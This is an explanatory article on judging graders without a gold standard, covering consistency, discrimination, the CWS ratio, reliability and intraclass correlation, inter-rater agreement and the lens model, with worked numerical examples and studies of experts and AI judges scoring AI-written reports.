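# Consistency and discrimination as measures of expertise without a gold standard

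## What can be known about a grader when nobody has the answers?

A grader is any person or AI system that assigns scores or labels to items, such as patient files or AI-written reports. Researchers usually measure a grader's skill by comparing the grader's scores with a gold standard, a trusted set of correct answers, but many items have no gold standard. Statisticians and psychologists have developed two ways to infer skill from the scores themselves. The first is to check whether a grader judges the same item consistently and tells different items apart. The Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio combines these two properties in a single number. The second is to have several graders judge the same items and estimate each grader's error rate from how they agree and disagree, for example with a latent class model, which treats the true answer as unknown.

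### Scoring reports that nobody can check

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, asked six AI models to design a study that would use public gene-activity data to predict which lung cancer patients respond to immunotherapy. For 12 of the 21 resulting analyses, the models could use a package of medical research instructions and tools made by the company that employs the authors. Two experts scored the analyses without knowing which ones had been written with the package. They gave those an average of 5.50 points out of 7 and the others 5.11, a difference of 0.39. But the two experts' scores for the same analysis differed by 0.67 points on average, and nobody checked whether the proposed gene sets and biomarkers were biologically valid, so there was no answer key to show which expert to trust.

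The usual test is to slip in some reports with known correct scores and see which expert comes closer. But a research plan has no single correct score, and checking every claim in a long report takes knowledge that its graders may not have. In *Deep Academic Survey* (2026), three outside experts in AI graded AI-written literature surveys, including some on subjects outside computer science. The organisers asked the experts to judge literature support, organisation, writing and completeness, but did not ask them to verify every technical claim.

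Sometimes a gold standard covers only part of the item. *Advancing Clinical Genomic Analysis with a Skill-Centred Agent* (Zheng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 223 genomics cases for which expert panels and curated databases had already published a classification, so a program could mark the final answer right or wrong. No such reference existed for the quality of the report around that answer, meaning how well it weighed the evidence or how much rewriting it needed, so the study relied on the opinions of nine clinicians.

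"Gold" labels may also be less reliable than their name suggests. Experts who checked factual claims for *NewsBench* (2026), a benchmark of AI news reporting, had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.39, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. A top tier of experts then decided the official labels. A grader who departs from those labels may have made a mistake, or may hold a reasonable view that the top tier did not share.

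Job titles and years of experience are only indirect evidence of expertise. In *Identifying Experts for the Design of Human-Centered Systems*, Hoffman (2023) criticizes the rule that ten years of practice make an expert, pointing out that a person can reach a merely competent level and stay there. His definition of an expert includes judgments that are "uncommonly accurate and reliable", and a CV measures neither accuracy nor reliability.

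### Five properties of scores and graders

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | A grader gives the same or nearly the same judgment when the same item returns. | An expert gives a report 5 points in March and 5 again in June. |
| Discrimination | A grader gives different judgments to items that differ. | The expert gives a careful report 6 points and a sloppy one 3. |
| Consensus | Different graders agree with one another. | Both experts give the careful report 6 points. |
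| Reliability | The share of the variation in scores that comes from the items and not from noise. | Differences between reports account for 60% of the variation, so reliability is 0.6. |
| Validity | The degree to which scores track the quality that the organiser wants to measure. | Reports with higher scores turn out to contain fewer errors. |

People often confuse reliability with validity. *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on the measurement of AI systems from the Stanford AIMS Lab, illustrates the difference with a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, so its readings are reliable but wrong. If a thermometer's readings vary at random, no single reading can be trusted to reflect the temperature. Validity therefore suffers when reliability is low, but high reliability doesn't show that a measure is valid.

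### Why a score varies

A score depends on the item, on the grader's stable habits and on momentary noise. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, write this as an equation:

score = true state + grader's severity + noise

They applied it to 2,611 recordings of job interviews that an AI agent conducted for a recruitment firm. Human reviewers watched the recordings and scored them in batches, about one every two weeks. The "true state" is how well the agent was working at the time of each batch, and the noise term includes everything specific to a single interview and any scoring errors.

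The reviewers differed greatly in severity. One scored 0.79 standard deviations below another on the batches they shared, and was the stricter of the two in all nine. The batch alone explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and adding the reviewer's identity raised that to 16.2%. The stricter reviewer joined partway through, which hid the agent's improvement. Raw scores stayed flat from March to August, while scores adjusted for severity rose by about 0.1 standard deviations a month. These figures come from one firm and mostly from two reviewers, so the size of the effect may well be different elsewhere.

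A grader's habit of being strict or lenient can vary with what is being judged, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points won't fully correct it. The stricter reviewer scored 1.40 standard deviations lower on latency, which requires deciding how long a pause is too long, but the two reviewers agreed on whether the video had frozen. The same reviewer was more lenient in flagging critical failures. Another well-known habit is the halo effect, in which a general impression of an item pulls all its separate scores in the same direction. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) audits AI essay graders for both severity and halo.

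Some habits are standards that the grader can explain and defend. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses to mental health prompts. They used a shared rubric with 5-point scales, which they had trained on together for 90 minutes. On the scale for how clearly a response set out the AI's limits, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2. In an interview afterwards, this psychiatrist explained that a high grade required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI and not to a professional. A colleague was satisfied if the response recommended professional help and did not present itself as therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 163 of the 170 responses that the colleague gave a 4. Neither was careless, so asking them to concentrate harder would not have closed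 the gap.

Momentary noise is the variation in the scores a grader gives the same item on different occasions while applying the same standards. It can come from a person's tiredness or the item they read just before, or from randomness in how a language model picks its words when the grader is an AI.

A fuller version of the equation splits the stable habits in two:

score = overall average + item + grader + (grader × item) + noise

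The "grader" term is general strictness or leniency. The "grader × item" term is a lasting opinion that one grader holds about one item, such as an expert's objection to a particular statistical method. If the parts are independent of one another, their variances (written V below) add up, and the reliability of a single score from a grader picked at random is

reliability = V(item) / [V(item) + V(grader) + V(grader × item) + V(noise)]

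In this version, both the graders' habits and momentary noise lower reliability, because the organiser does not know whose habits will affect a given score. Statisticians estimate the fraction with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. Jafari and colleagues obtained an ICC of 0.27 across all their scales, so about 27% of the variation in ratings came from real differences between the AI responses. For the lung cancer analyses, Yao and colleagues obtained −0.15. A true share of variance cannot be negative, but an estimate from a small sample can be when the graders disagree a lot and the items differ little. With two experts and 21 outputs, the organiser can mainly conclude that the scores contain very little usable information about which output was better.

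An organiser might average the graders' scores instead of choosing between graders. If single scores have reliability r, the average of k graders' scores has reliability kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. For three psychiatrists at 0.27, this gives about 0.53, which matches the figure that Jafari and colleagues report. They still object to averaging, because a midpoint between two incompatible standards is a standard that none of the psychiatrists holds. This objection is good when the graders disagree on principle, but much weaker when they differ through inattention.

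### Evidence from repetition and evidence from agreement

To find out which kind of disagreement they are dealing with, organisers can compare a grader with themselves or with other graders. The equation above shows what each comparison picks up. If one grader scores the same item twice, the item, the grader and the grader's opinion of that item are the same both times, so they cancel:

expected squared difference = 2 × V(noise)

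If two graders score the same item once each, only the item cancels:

expected squared difference = 2 × [V(grader) + V(grader × item) + V(noise)]

The item's true quality drops out of both lines, so neither comparison needs a gold standard. For the same reason, an error that every grader makes every time won't show up in either comparison.

Repeated scores from the same grader isolate the noise in that grader's judgments, while agreement between graders mixes the noise with their habits. The Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about AI models that answer test questions, where only repeated trials can separate a model's lasting strength on a question from a lucky guess. In the lung cancer study, each expert scored each output once. Their average gap of 0.67 points could therefore reflect two steady experts with different standards, or two experts who would each have given a different score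 a week later. The first case calls for a discussion of the standards and the second for more scores per output, but the data don't distinguish the two cases.

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) reports both kinds of evidence for the language model GPT-5.6 Luna, which it used to judge how AI systems behave in conversations. The model made the same 240 judgments three times. All three verdicts matched in 82.5% of cases, and pairs of runs agreed 88.3% of the time on average. Human reviewers separately made 87 assessments of the model's judgments, agreeing in 70, disagreeing in 6 and remaining unsure in 11. The repeated runs measure how much the grader's verdicts change, while the human reviews measure whether people accept them, and a grader could do well on either measure and badly on the other.

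Raw agreement rates need some care, because graders who label at random will also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), experts compared 5,651 pairs of AI-written research reports, with three experts on each pair. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. If chance agreement on a two-way choice is 50%, kappa is (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5), or about 0.43. The paper reports 0.428, using an extension of kappa to more than two graders. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), pairs of scientists judged whether 908 comments from human and AI peer reviews were correct. They agreed more often, on 85.8% of the comments, but kappa was only 0.28. These figures imply chance agreement of about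 80%, which happens when graders put roughly nine comments in ten in the same category. Opinions differ on how to define chance agreement here, and another correction, Gwet's AC1, gives 0.82 for the same judgments.

Graders can also agree only slightly more often than chance. In *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), 50 people with graduate training chose the better report from pairs of AI-written research reports. Two people who saw the same pair agreed 58% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

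### What each kind of evidence requires

Measuring agreement requires several graders to rate the same items, however many ratings a study collects. The nine clinicians in the genomics study produced 5,352 ratings of 669 reports, but Zheng and colleagues gave each report to only one clinician, so they could not estimate agreement. If one clinician's average was lower than another's, that clinician could have been stricter or could have had harder cases. Their main comparison, between three AI systems, was protected from this problem because the same clinician rated all three systems' reports on a given case, so that clinician's general strictness would have affected all three.

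Partial overlap between reviewers is often enough to measure severity. Zhang and Esposito advise firms to give a fraction of every batch to two reviewers and to keep at least one reviewer on every batch. Their own reviewers worked on the same batches but not the same recordings. This works as long as neither reviewer gets the harder interviews, but it does not show whether two reviewers would agree about a particular interview.

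Repeat grading can test a single grader, which makes it attractive where specialists are scarce. The organiser sends some items back to the grader. If the grader is a person, the items must return late enough, or well enough disguised, to be judged afresh and not scored from memory. The items must also differ in ways that matter. A grader who gives every report a 5 will repeat every score perfectly. The psychiatrist who gave a 2 to 92% of the responses would probably have looked very consistent on a second round too. The repeated scores on that scale would have been little evidence of skill, whether the psychiatrist's standard was too strict or nearly all 360 responses had the same fault.

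## Why must an expert agree with themselves and tell cases apart?

Hillel Einhorn, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, proposed a set of conditions for expertise in *Expert Judgment: Some Necessary Conditions and an Example* (1974). He offered them as necessary but not sufficient. A person who fails any of them is not an expert, but a person could meet all of them and still judge badly.

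### Einhorn's conditions and the pathologists

Einhorn divided an expert's work into three tasks. The expert picks out the relevant features of a case, which psychologists call cues, judges how much of each cue is present, and combines the cues into an overall judgment. He argued that experts in the same field should group the cues in similar ways and give them similar weights when combining them. When measuring a cue, an expert should get the same reading on a second look, come close to other experts' readings, and judge that cue independently of the others. If a pathologist's readings of two unrelated features always rise and fall together, the halo effect is probably the cause.

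His example was a study of three pathologists who judged biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. Later summaries give a correlation of about 0.50 between a pathologist's first and second judgments of the same slides, and about 0.55 between different pathologists. (A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.) The gap of 0.05 could easily be chance, though it is odd for people to agree with their colleagues more than with themselves.

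In a 1972 study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, Einhorn also compared pathologists' judgments with an outcome. Their overall ratings of severity had almost no correlation with how long the patients survived. But when he put their readings of the separate cues into a regression, a formula that weights each cue to fit the outcome as well as possible, it did predict survival. The pathologists had therefore extracted useful information from the slides but lost it when they combined it into an overall rating. The comparison was somewhat unfair to them, since Einhorn fitted the formula to survival times and they had only been rating severity.

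### How inconsistency limits accuracy

Einhorn's demand for self-agreement has a mathematical basis. Suppose that a grader scores a set of items twice, and write each score as

score = stable opinion + noise

The stable opinion is the average score that the grader would give the item over many separate occasions. It includes the grader's personal standards and mistaken beliefs, so it may be far from the truth. The derivation assumes that the noise averages zero, is equally large on both occasions, and is unrelated to the stable opinion, to the item's true quality and to the noise on the other occasion. The variances then add up:

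V(score) = V(stable opinion) + V(noise)

Only the stable opinion is common to both scores of an item, so the correlation between the first and second scores is

r = V(stable opinion) / [V(stable opinion) + V(noise)]

This is the reliability of one grader's scores. It counts the grader's lasting opinions about particular items as signal, whereas the ICC for a randomly picked grader counts them as error. The psychiatrists' ICC of 0.27 therefore doesn't measure how reliable any one of them was.

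The noise has no relationship with the truth, so it adds nothing to the covariance between scores and truth. But it does spread the scores out, which shrinks the correlation by the ratio of the stable opinion's standard deviation to the score's standard deviation. That ratio is √r, so

correlation(score, truth) = correlation(stable opinion, truth) × √r

No correlation can be greater than 1, which gives the ceiling:

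correlation(score, truth) ≤ √r

A grader with a reliability of 0.64 can have a correlation with the truth of at most 0.80. For the pathologists, whose reliability was 0.50, the maximum is about 0.71. A correlation of 0.90 with the truth requires a reliability of at least 0.81. The maximum correlation is higher than the reliability because reliability compares two noisy scores from the same grader, while the correlation with the truth involves only one noisy score.

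A grader's scores can correlate with the truth less than the ceiling allows. If a grader with a reliability of 0.64 has stable opinions that correlate 0.50 with the truth, the scores correlate 0.50 × 0.80 = 0.40 with it, where 0.80 is the square root of the reliability. If the stable opinions are uncorrelated with the truth, so are the scores, however reliable the grader is.

It also concerns only how well the scores track differences between items, not whether they are at the right level. A grader who is always one point too harsh has the same fault as the thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, and neither a correlation with the truth nor the ceiling would reveal it.

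### When the ceiling doesn't hold

The assumptions can fail in ways that make a grader look worse or better than they are. Suppose a trainee scores at random in the first round, then learns the job and scores perfectly in the second. The scores from the two rounds are uncorrelated, but the second-round scores are perfectly valid. The derivation doesn't apply because the trainee's opinions changed between rounds. A similar problem arises if the item changes, as when a patient recovers between two examinations.

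Memory causes the opposite problem. If graders recognise an item and repeat their earlier score, the second score contains the same noise as the first. The measured reliability is then too high, and so is the ceiling that an organiser calculates from it.

Reliability also depends on which items the organiser chooses. Suppose a grader's noise has a variance of 1. On a varied set of reports, where the grader's stable opinions have a variance of 4, reliability is 4/5, or 0.80. On a set of very similar reports, where that variance is only 0.25, reliability is 0.25/1.25, or 0.20. The ceiling falls from 0.89 to 0.45, although the grader's noise is the same. Low reliability therefore limits how well the grader can rank those particular items, but it isn't a fixed trait of the grader.

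### Why averaging repeated judgments helps

If noise lowers the ceiling, an organiser can raise it by averaging several scores from the same grader. *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise* (Martini and Sprenger, 2015) gives the general formula for combining estimates whose errors are independent and average zero. The expected squared error of the combination is the sum of each estimate's error variance multiplied by the square of its weight. With k scores of equal quality, each weighted 1/k, the error variance falls to V(noise)/k, so the average of four scores has a quarter of the error variance of a single score.

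The stable opinion is the same every time, so averaging does not change it. The reliability of the average follows the formula given earlier for averaging several graders, kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]. The table starts from a reliability of 0.64, and its last column assumes that the grader's stable opinions correlate 0.60 with the truth.

| Scores averaged | Reliability | Ceiling | Actual correlation with the truth |
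|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.58 |

The ceiling approaches 1, but the actual correlation cannot exceed 0.60. Averaging one grader's scores measures that grader's opinion more accurately, but it doesn't remove any lasting misconception. Averaging scores from different graders can also cancel out personal opinions if the graders don't share them.

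In the model that Martini and Sprenger describe, the best weight for each estimate is inversely proportional to its error variance, so an estimator with half the variance should count twice as much. The model treats every estimator as unbiased, so scatter is the only kind of error. Real graders can be biased, so the most self-consistent ones should not automatically get the most weight, because a consistent grader with a bad standard may deserve less weight than an erratic one with a good standard.

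### Why consistency and discrimination are worthless alone

An organiser who judged graders only by how consistently they re-score the same report would rank a grader who gives every report a 6 above every real expert. But that grader's scores never vary, so they contain no information about which report is better, and the grader's reliability is undefined (0/0).

Suppose a grader picks a number from 1 to 7 at random each time. Two different reports get different scores six times out of seven, so the grader appears to tell reports apart. But the same report also gets a different score six times out of seven when it is graded again. The expected squared difference is 8 in both cases, and reliability is zero. Differences between items are evidence of discrimination only if they are larger than noise alone would produce.

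Graders can also easily gain consistency by giving up discrimination, or the reverse, but they need to evaluate the items properly to achieve both at once. Suppose a nervous grader moves every score halfway towards the middle of the scale. The squared differences between repeated scores fall to a quarter, which looks like a large gain in consistency. The squared differences between items also fall to a quarter, so reliability doesn't change. David Weiss and James Shanteau, the psychologists who proposed the CWS ratio in 2003, made this trade-off central to their index.

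Discrimination is necessary only when the items differ in the quality being judged. An expert who receives ten equally good reports should give them all the same score. Lee et al. (2012) describe discrimination and consistency as the key requirements in a prominent theory of expertise, and note that researchers have applied the theory in fields including auditing, hiring, medicine and the oil and gas industry.

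### Consistency in the lens model

The reliability ceiling treats a grader's stable opinion as a single quantity. The lens model, which grew out of the work of the psychologist Egon Brunswik, looks inside that opinion by asking how the grader uses cues. In medicine, the cues might be symptoms, physical signs and laboratory results. The researcher fits two regressions on the same cues, one to predict the true state of each case and one to predict the grader's scores. The lens model equation connects them:

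rₐ = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

- rₐ, called achievement, is the correlation between the grader's scores and the truth.
- Rₑ is the correlation between the truth and its prediction from the cues. It measures how predictable the task is.
- Rₛ is the correlation between the grader's scores and their prediction from the cues. It measures how consistently the grader applies a linear rule, meaning one that multiplies each cue by a fixed weight and adds up the results.
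- G is the correlation between the two sets of predictions. It is high when the grader weights the cues in the way the task requires.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the grader knows something relevant that the linear rules miss.

The equation follows from splitting the truth and the scores each into a part predicted from the cues and a remainder. In a regression, the remainder is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of the cues. The covariance between scores and truth is therefore the covariance of the two predictions plus the covariance of the two remainders, and dividing by the standard deviations of the scores and the truth gives the equation's two terms.

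If G is 0.9, Rₑ is 0.8 and C is zero, a grader with an Rₛ of 0.7 has an achievement of about 0.50. Applying the same rule perfectly would raise the grader's achievement to 0.72, without the grader learning anything new about the task. But if G is zero, achievement stays at zero however consistent the grader is, and if G is negative because the grader's knowledge is false, greater consistency pushes achievement further below zero.

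Rₛ and the repeat reliability r measure different things. A grader who fails every report with a fabricated citation, and otherwise scores on the quality of the argument, may repeat every score exactly. A linear rule would still predict those scores imperfectly, so Rₛ would be below 1. The same derivation as before shows that Rₛ cannot exceed √r when the noise is unrelated to the cues.

Researchers have tested the value of consistency by replacing judges with regressions fitted to those judges' own past decisions, a method called bootstrapping. The regression applies a judge's approximate rule without noise. Reviews have generally found that the regressions do slightly better than the judges, although results vary a lot between studies. The gain only partly measures how much noise harms judgment, because a regression also discards any useful knowledge that its linear rule can't represent.

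### Consistent judges are not always better judges

Forecasting gives a direct test of whether people who agree with themselves are also more accurate. Forecasters are coherent if their probabilities obey the laws of probability, for instance if the chances of all possible outcomes add up to 100%, and calibrated if events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009) argue in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that forecasters must be coherent to be calibrated, just as a measure must be reliable to be valid.

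Two earlier studies by Wright and his collaborators, from 1988 and 1994, found no relationship between people's coherence and their calibration. In the 1988 study, the researchers also calculated the probabilities of combined events from people's judgments of simpler ones. These calculated probabilities were coherent by construction, but they were no better calibrated than the probabilities people had judged directly. If the simpler judgments are biased, the calculated probabilities will be biased too, even when the arithmetic is correct.

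These results count against using coherence to pick out good forecasters, at least among the people tested. Coherence could still be necessary, because a necessary condition only rules out people who don't meet it. Among people who are coherent enough, accuracy can depend on other things, such as knowledge and feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, give the example of an astrologer, whose reasoning can be consistent and even eloquent but have no link to performance.

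### Must experts agree with one another?

Einhorn's requirement that experts agree with each other has been more controversial than his requirement that they agree with themselves. The argument for it is that if each item has one right answer and experts' judgments are close to it, those judgments must also be close to each other. Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, accepts both requirements for wine judging.

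Weiss and Shanteau rejected the requirement that experts agree with each other in *The Vice of Consensus and the Virtue of Consistency* (2004), because people can agree on poor answers. If everyone who multiplies 34 by 62 in their head first rounds both numbers to the nearest ten, they will all answer 1,800, but the correct answer is 2,108. Agreement therefore doesn't prove accuracy, though it could still be necessary for expertise. To show that experts can disagree, Weiss and Shanteau need cases in which skilled people give different answers.

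Livestock judges are their best-known candidates. Ruth Phelps and Shanteau studied experienced judges of breeding pigs in research published in 1978. The correlations usually cited from this work are about 0.96 between a judge's own repeated judgments and about 0.50 between different judges. Noise cannot explain that gap. Under the assumptions used for the ceiling, the correlation between two graders, A and B, is

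correlation(A, B) = correlation(A's stable opinion, B's stable opinion) × √(r of A × r of B)

With both reliabilities at 0.96, the correlation between the judges' stable opinions must be about 0.50 / 0.96, or 0.52. Asking each judge to look again and averaging the results would hardly bring them closer together, because they held settled and different views about what makes a good pig.

Whether this disqualifies them depends on whether there was one right answer. If there was, their disagreement limits how accurate they could have been as a group. Two judges with a correlation of 0.50 cannot both correlate with the truth at more than √[(1 + 0.50)/2], or about 0.87. In a large panel whose members correlate 0.50 with each other on average, the average correlation with the truth cannot exceed √0.50, or about 0.71. But one member could still be perfect while the others were mediocre. Low consensus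 can therefore show that not all of a panel's members are excellent judges, but not that any particular member is a poor one.

If there was no single right answer, disagreement doesn't limit how skilled the judges can be as a group. One judge may value traits that matter for breeding and another traits that matter for meat, and each may apply their standard with great skill. Shanteau notes in *What Does It Mean When Experts Disagree?* (2001) that decision researchers often seem perplexed by large and consistent disagreements between experts, although people have historically seen disagreement as necessary. An organiser who wants all graders to apply one agreed standard still has a good reason to demand consensus, but consensus then depends on whether the graders follow that standard as well as on their skill.

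Experts in other fields agree much more closely. Broomell and Budescu (2009), in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, cite correlations between experts of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting. They suggest that in many cases consulting many experts isn't worthwhile, because each additional one contributes so little. This is true whether the experts are all close to the truth or all rely on the same misleading information.

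Ashton compared wine judging with six other fields, including medicine, auditing and meteorology, and found that reliability was higher than consensus in every one. The equation for two graders explains why this is usually so, since noise lowers both figures and differences of opinion lower only consensus. Wine judges were, on average, substantially worse than the other professionals on both measures, and Ashton found little support for regarding experienced wine judges as experts. Their low consensus is weaker evidence against them than their low reliability, because two skilled judges may simply like different wines, but a difference in taste between two people can't explain why one person gives the same wine different scores. Ashton also found tremendous variation between judges in every field, so an individual may be good at the job even if the profession's average is poor.

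## How is the ratio of discrimination to inconsistency calculated?

The statistician William Cochran proposed using an F-ratio to compare response instruments, such as two rating scales. An F-ratio divides the variation between groups by the variation within them. If people score the same items on both scales, the scale with the larger F-ratio separates the items better relative to its noise. Weiss and Shanteau arrived at the ratio independently and applied it to people, whose judgments they likened to the readings of a measuring instrument. *Criteria for performance evaluation* (Weiss, Brennan and colleagues, 2009) explains that the name CWS combines the initials of Cochran, Weiss and Shanteau.

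The general formula is

CWS ratio = discrimination / inconsistency

Weiss and Shanteau deliberately left open how to measure the two parts. For numerical scores, researchers normally use mean squares, which are sums of squared differences divided by the number of independent differences they contain. If a grader scores n items k times each, then

discrimination = k × sum of (item's average − overall average)² / (n − 1)

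inconsistency = sum of (score − item's average)² / [n × (k − 1)]

The first sum has one term for each item and the second has one for each score. Discrimination is the mean square between items, and inconsistency is the mean square between repetitions of the same item.

The factor k makes the two parts comparable. Averaging k scores divides the noise variance by k, and multiplying by k reverses this. If a grader cannot tell the items apart, both parts therefore estimate the noise variance, and the ratio should be near 1. A ratio well above 1 means that the items' averages differ by more than noise would explain.

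### Three graders and four reports

Suppose three graders each score the same four reports twice, on a scale from 0 to 10. Grader A gives the first report a 2 and then a 3, which average 2.5. The averages for A's other reports are 4.5, 6.5 and 8.5, and the overall average is 5.5. The four averages are 3, 1, 1 and 3 points away from 5.5, so their squared distances add up to 20. Multiplying 20 by the number of repetitions, 2, and dividing by one less than the number of reports, 3, gives a discrimination of 13.33.

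Each of A's scores is half a point from its report's average, so the eight squared distances are 0.25 each and add up to 2. Dividing this sum by 4 × (2 − 1) gives an inconsistency of 0.5. The ratio of discrimination to inconsistency is then 13.33 / 0.5, or 26.7. The table shows the same steps for all three graders.

| Step | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores | (2,3) (4,5) (6,7) (8,9) | (2,6) (7,3) (5,9) (8,4) | (6,6) (6,7) (6,6) (7,6) |
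| Report averages | 2.5, 4.5, 6.5, 8.5 | 4, 5, 7, 6 | 6, 6.5, 6, 6.5 |
| Overall average | 5.5 | 5.5 | 6.25 |
| Squared distances between reports | 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20 | 2.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 + 0.25 = 5 | 4 × 0.0625 = 0.25 |
| Discrimination | 2 × 20 / 3 = 13.33 | 2 × 5 / 3 = 3.33 | 2 × 0.25 / 3 = 0.17 |
| Squared distances between repetitions | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 4 × 8 = 32 | 0 + 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1 |
| Inconsistency | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 32 / 4 = 8 | 1 / 4 = 0.25 |
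| CWS ratio | 26.7 | 0.42 | 0.67 |

Grader B uses most of the scale and seems to have strong opinions, but changes every score by four points between rounds. In the first round, B scores the fourth report highest and the first report lowest. In the second round, B scores the third report highest and the second report lowest.

Grader C is consistent but shows little sign of discriminating between the reports. C gives almost everything a 6, and C's averages for the four reports differ by at most half a point, which is about what C's inconsistency alone would produce. An organiser who looked only at consistency would still choose C, because C's inconsistency is half of A's. C may not notice the differences between the reports, or may think them too small to be worth a point. Using a scale from 0 to 100 could help show which is true.

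C's ratio is slightly higher than B's, but this doesn't make C the better grader, since neither has shown any ability to tell the reports apart. A's high ratio also doesn't prove that A is right. A grader who ranked the reports in the opposite order, with grades of (8,7) (6,5) (4,3) (2,1), would also score 26.7.

Grader A's second score is always exactly one point higher than the first. A ranked the reports identically both times but became more lenient, and the formula counts this shift as inconsistency. If the organiser subtracted each round's average from that round's scores before comparing them, A's inconsistency would be zero. Whether to do this depends on how the organiser will use the scores. If A grades some reports in March and others in June, the shift will distort the comparison between them and should count. If A always grades competing reports in one sitting, the shift does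 no harm.

### Converting the ratio to a reliability

The size of the ratio depends on the number of repetitions, so a 9 from one study may not mean the same as a 9 from another. In the long run, discrimination and inconsistency average

discrimination: V(noise) + k × V(stable opinion)

inconsistency: V(noise)

where V again stands for variance. The ratio F is therefore an estimate of

1 + k × V(stable opinion) / V(noise)

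If a grader's stable opinions have a variance of 4 and the noise has a variance of 1, this comes to 9 with two repetitions and 17 with four, although the grader is equally good in both cases. Solving for the share of the variance that comes from stable opinions removes the dependence on k:

intraclass correlation = (F − 1) / (F + k − 1)

A ratio of 9 with two repetitions gives an intraclass correlation of 8/10, and a ratio of 17 with four repetitions gives 16/20, so both are 0.80. The intraclass correlation estimates the reliability of one grader's scores, which is the r in the ceiling on accuracy. For A it is 25.67 / 27.67, or 0.93. If this estimate is right, the correlation between A's scores and the truth can be at most √0.93, or about 0.96.

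For B and C, the formula gives −0.41 and −0.20. These negative values are no evidence of discrimination. With two repetitions, the intraclass correlation lies between −1 and 1, while the CWS ratio has no upper limit.

The intraclass correlation makes very large ratios easier to interpret because it has an upper limit. *Expertise-based ranking of experts* (Herowati, Ciptomulyono and colleagues, 2017) reworks an example from a study in which physicians estimated the probability that patients had chronic heart failure. One physician judged five of the patients twice, giving them 96 and 96, 18 and 12, 94 and 91, 95 and 98, and 25 and 27. Discrimination is 3,365 and inconsistency is 5.8, so the ratio is 580. That is more than 20 times Grader A's ratio, but the physician's intraclass correlation is 0.997, compared with Grader A's 0.93. Both are very reliable on the cases they saw, and the physician's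 five patients fell into two widely separated groups, which made a high ratio easier to get.

If graders have the same number of repetitions, the two measures always rank them in the same order. The rankings can differ when an organiser averages results over several tasks, because one very large ratio can dominate the average. Weiss and colleagues take the square root of each ratio, average the roots and square the result. For ratios of 1 and 25 this gives 9, whereas the ordinary average is 13.

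### How much of the ratio is luck?

A ratio based on four reports and two repetitions is very uncertain. Suppose a grader's scores are pure noise that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve). The ratio will be below 0.94 half the time and above 6.6 one time in 20. It can be that high because the two scores for each report sometimes happen to be close together, which makes the denominator tiny. Because of these occasional huge ratios, the average is 2, not 1.

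Organisers can put a 95% interval around the ratio with a table of the F distribution, which lists how large an F-ratio can get by chance:

- For the lower limit, divide the ratio by the 97.5th percentile of the F distribution with n − 1 and n(k − 1) degrees of freedom.
- For the upper limit, multiply the ratio by the 97.5th percentile with the two degrees of freedom swapped.

For four reports scored twice, the degrees of freedom are 3 and 4, and the two percentiles are 9.98 and 15.10. Grader A's interval runs from 26.7 / 9.98 = 2.7 to 26.7 × 15.10 = 403. Converting both limits gives a reliability between 0.46 and 0.995. The upper limits on reliability for B and C are 0.73 and 0.82. Four reports were enough to show that A could tell them apart, but too few to rule out that B and C are fairly good graders who scored unusually badly this time.

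The next table shows how the interval narrows with more items. In each row the grader scores every item twice and has a ratio of 9, which corresponds to a reliability of 0.80.

| Items | 95% interval for the ratio | 95% interval for reliability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 to 84 | 0.10 to 0.98 |
| 10 | 2.4 to 36 | 0.41 to 0.95 |
| 20 | 3.6 to 23 | 0.57 to 0.92 |
| 40 | 4.8 to 17 | 0.65 to 0.89 |

If a grader can give only 40 scores, scoring 20 items twice usually gives a more precise result than scoring 10 items four times, at least for graders whose reliability is high. The extra items improve the estimate of discrimination, which is poor with only 10 items however often the grader scores them.

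These intervals assume that the noise and the grader's stable opinions about the items are both normally distributed, and that the noise is equally large for every item. Scores on a short scale, or items that fall into two groups like the physician's patients, don't fit these assumptions well. An organiser with enough items can instead have a computer repeatedly draw new sets of items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, and recalculate the reliability for each new set. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate interval.

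### Comparing and selecting graders

To decide whether one grader is better than another, an organiser has to allow for the uncertainty in both ratios. Schumann and Bradley (1957), in *The Comparison of the Sensitivities of Similar Experiments*, developed a test that compares two F-ratios, originally to find which of two measurement scales or experimental techniques was more sensitive. They derived how the quotient of two F-ratios varies by chance and tabulated critical values for one-sided tests at the 5% level. The test mainly covers experiments of the same size, which suits two graders who score the same items the same number of times. The experiments must also be independent, so the graders must not discuss the items.

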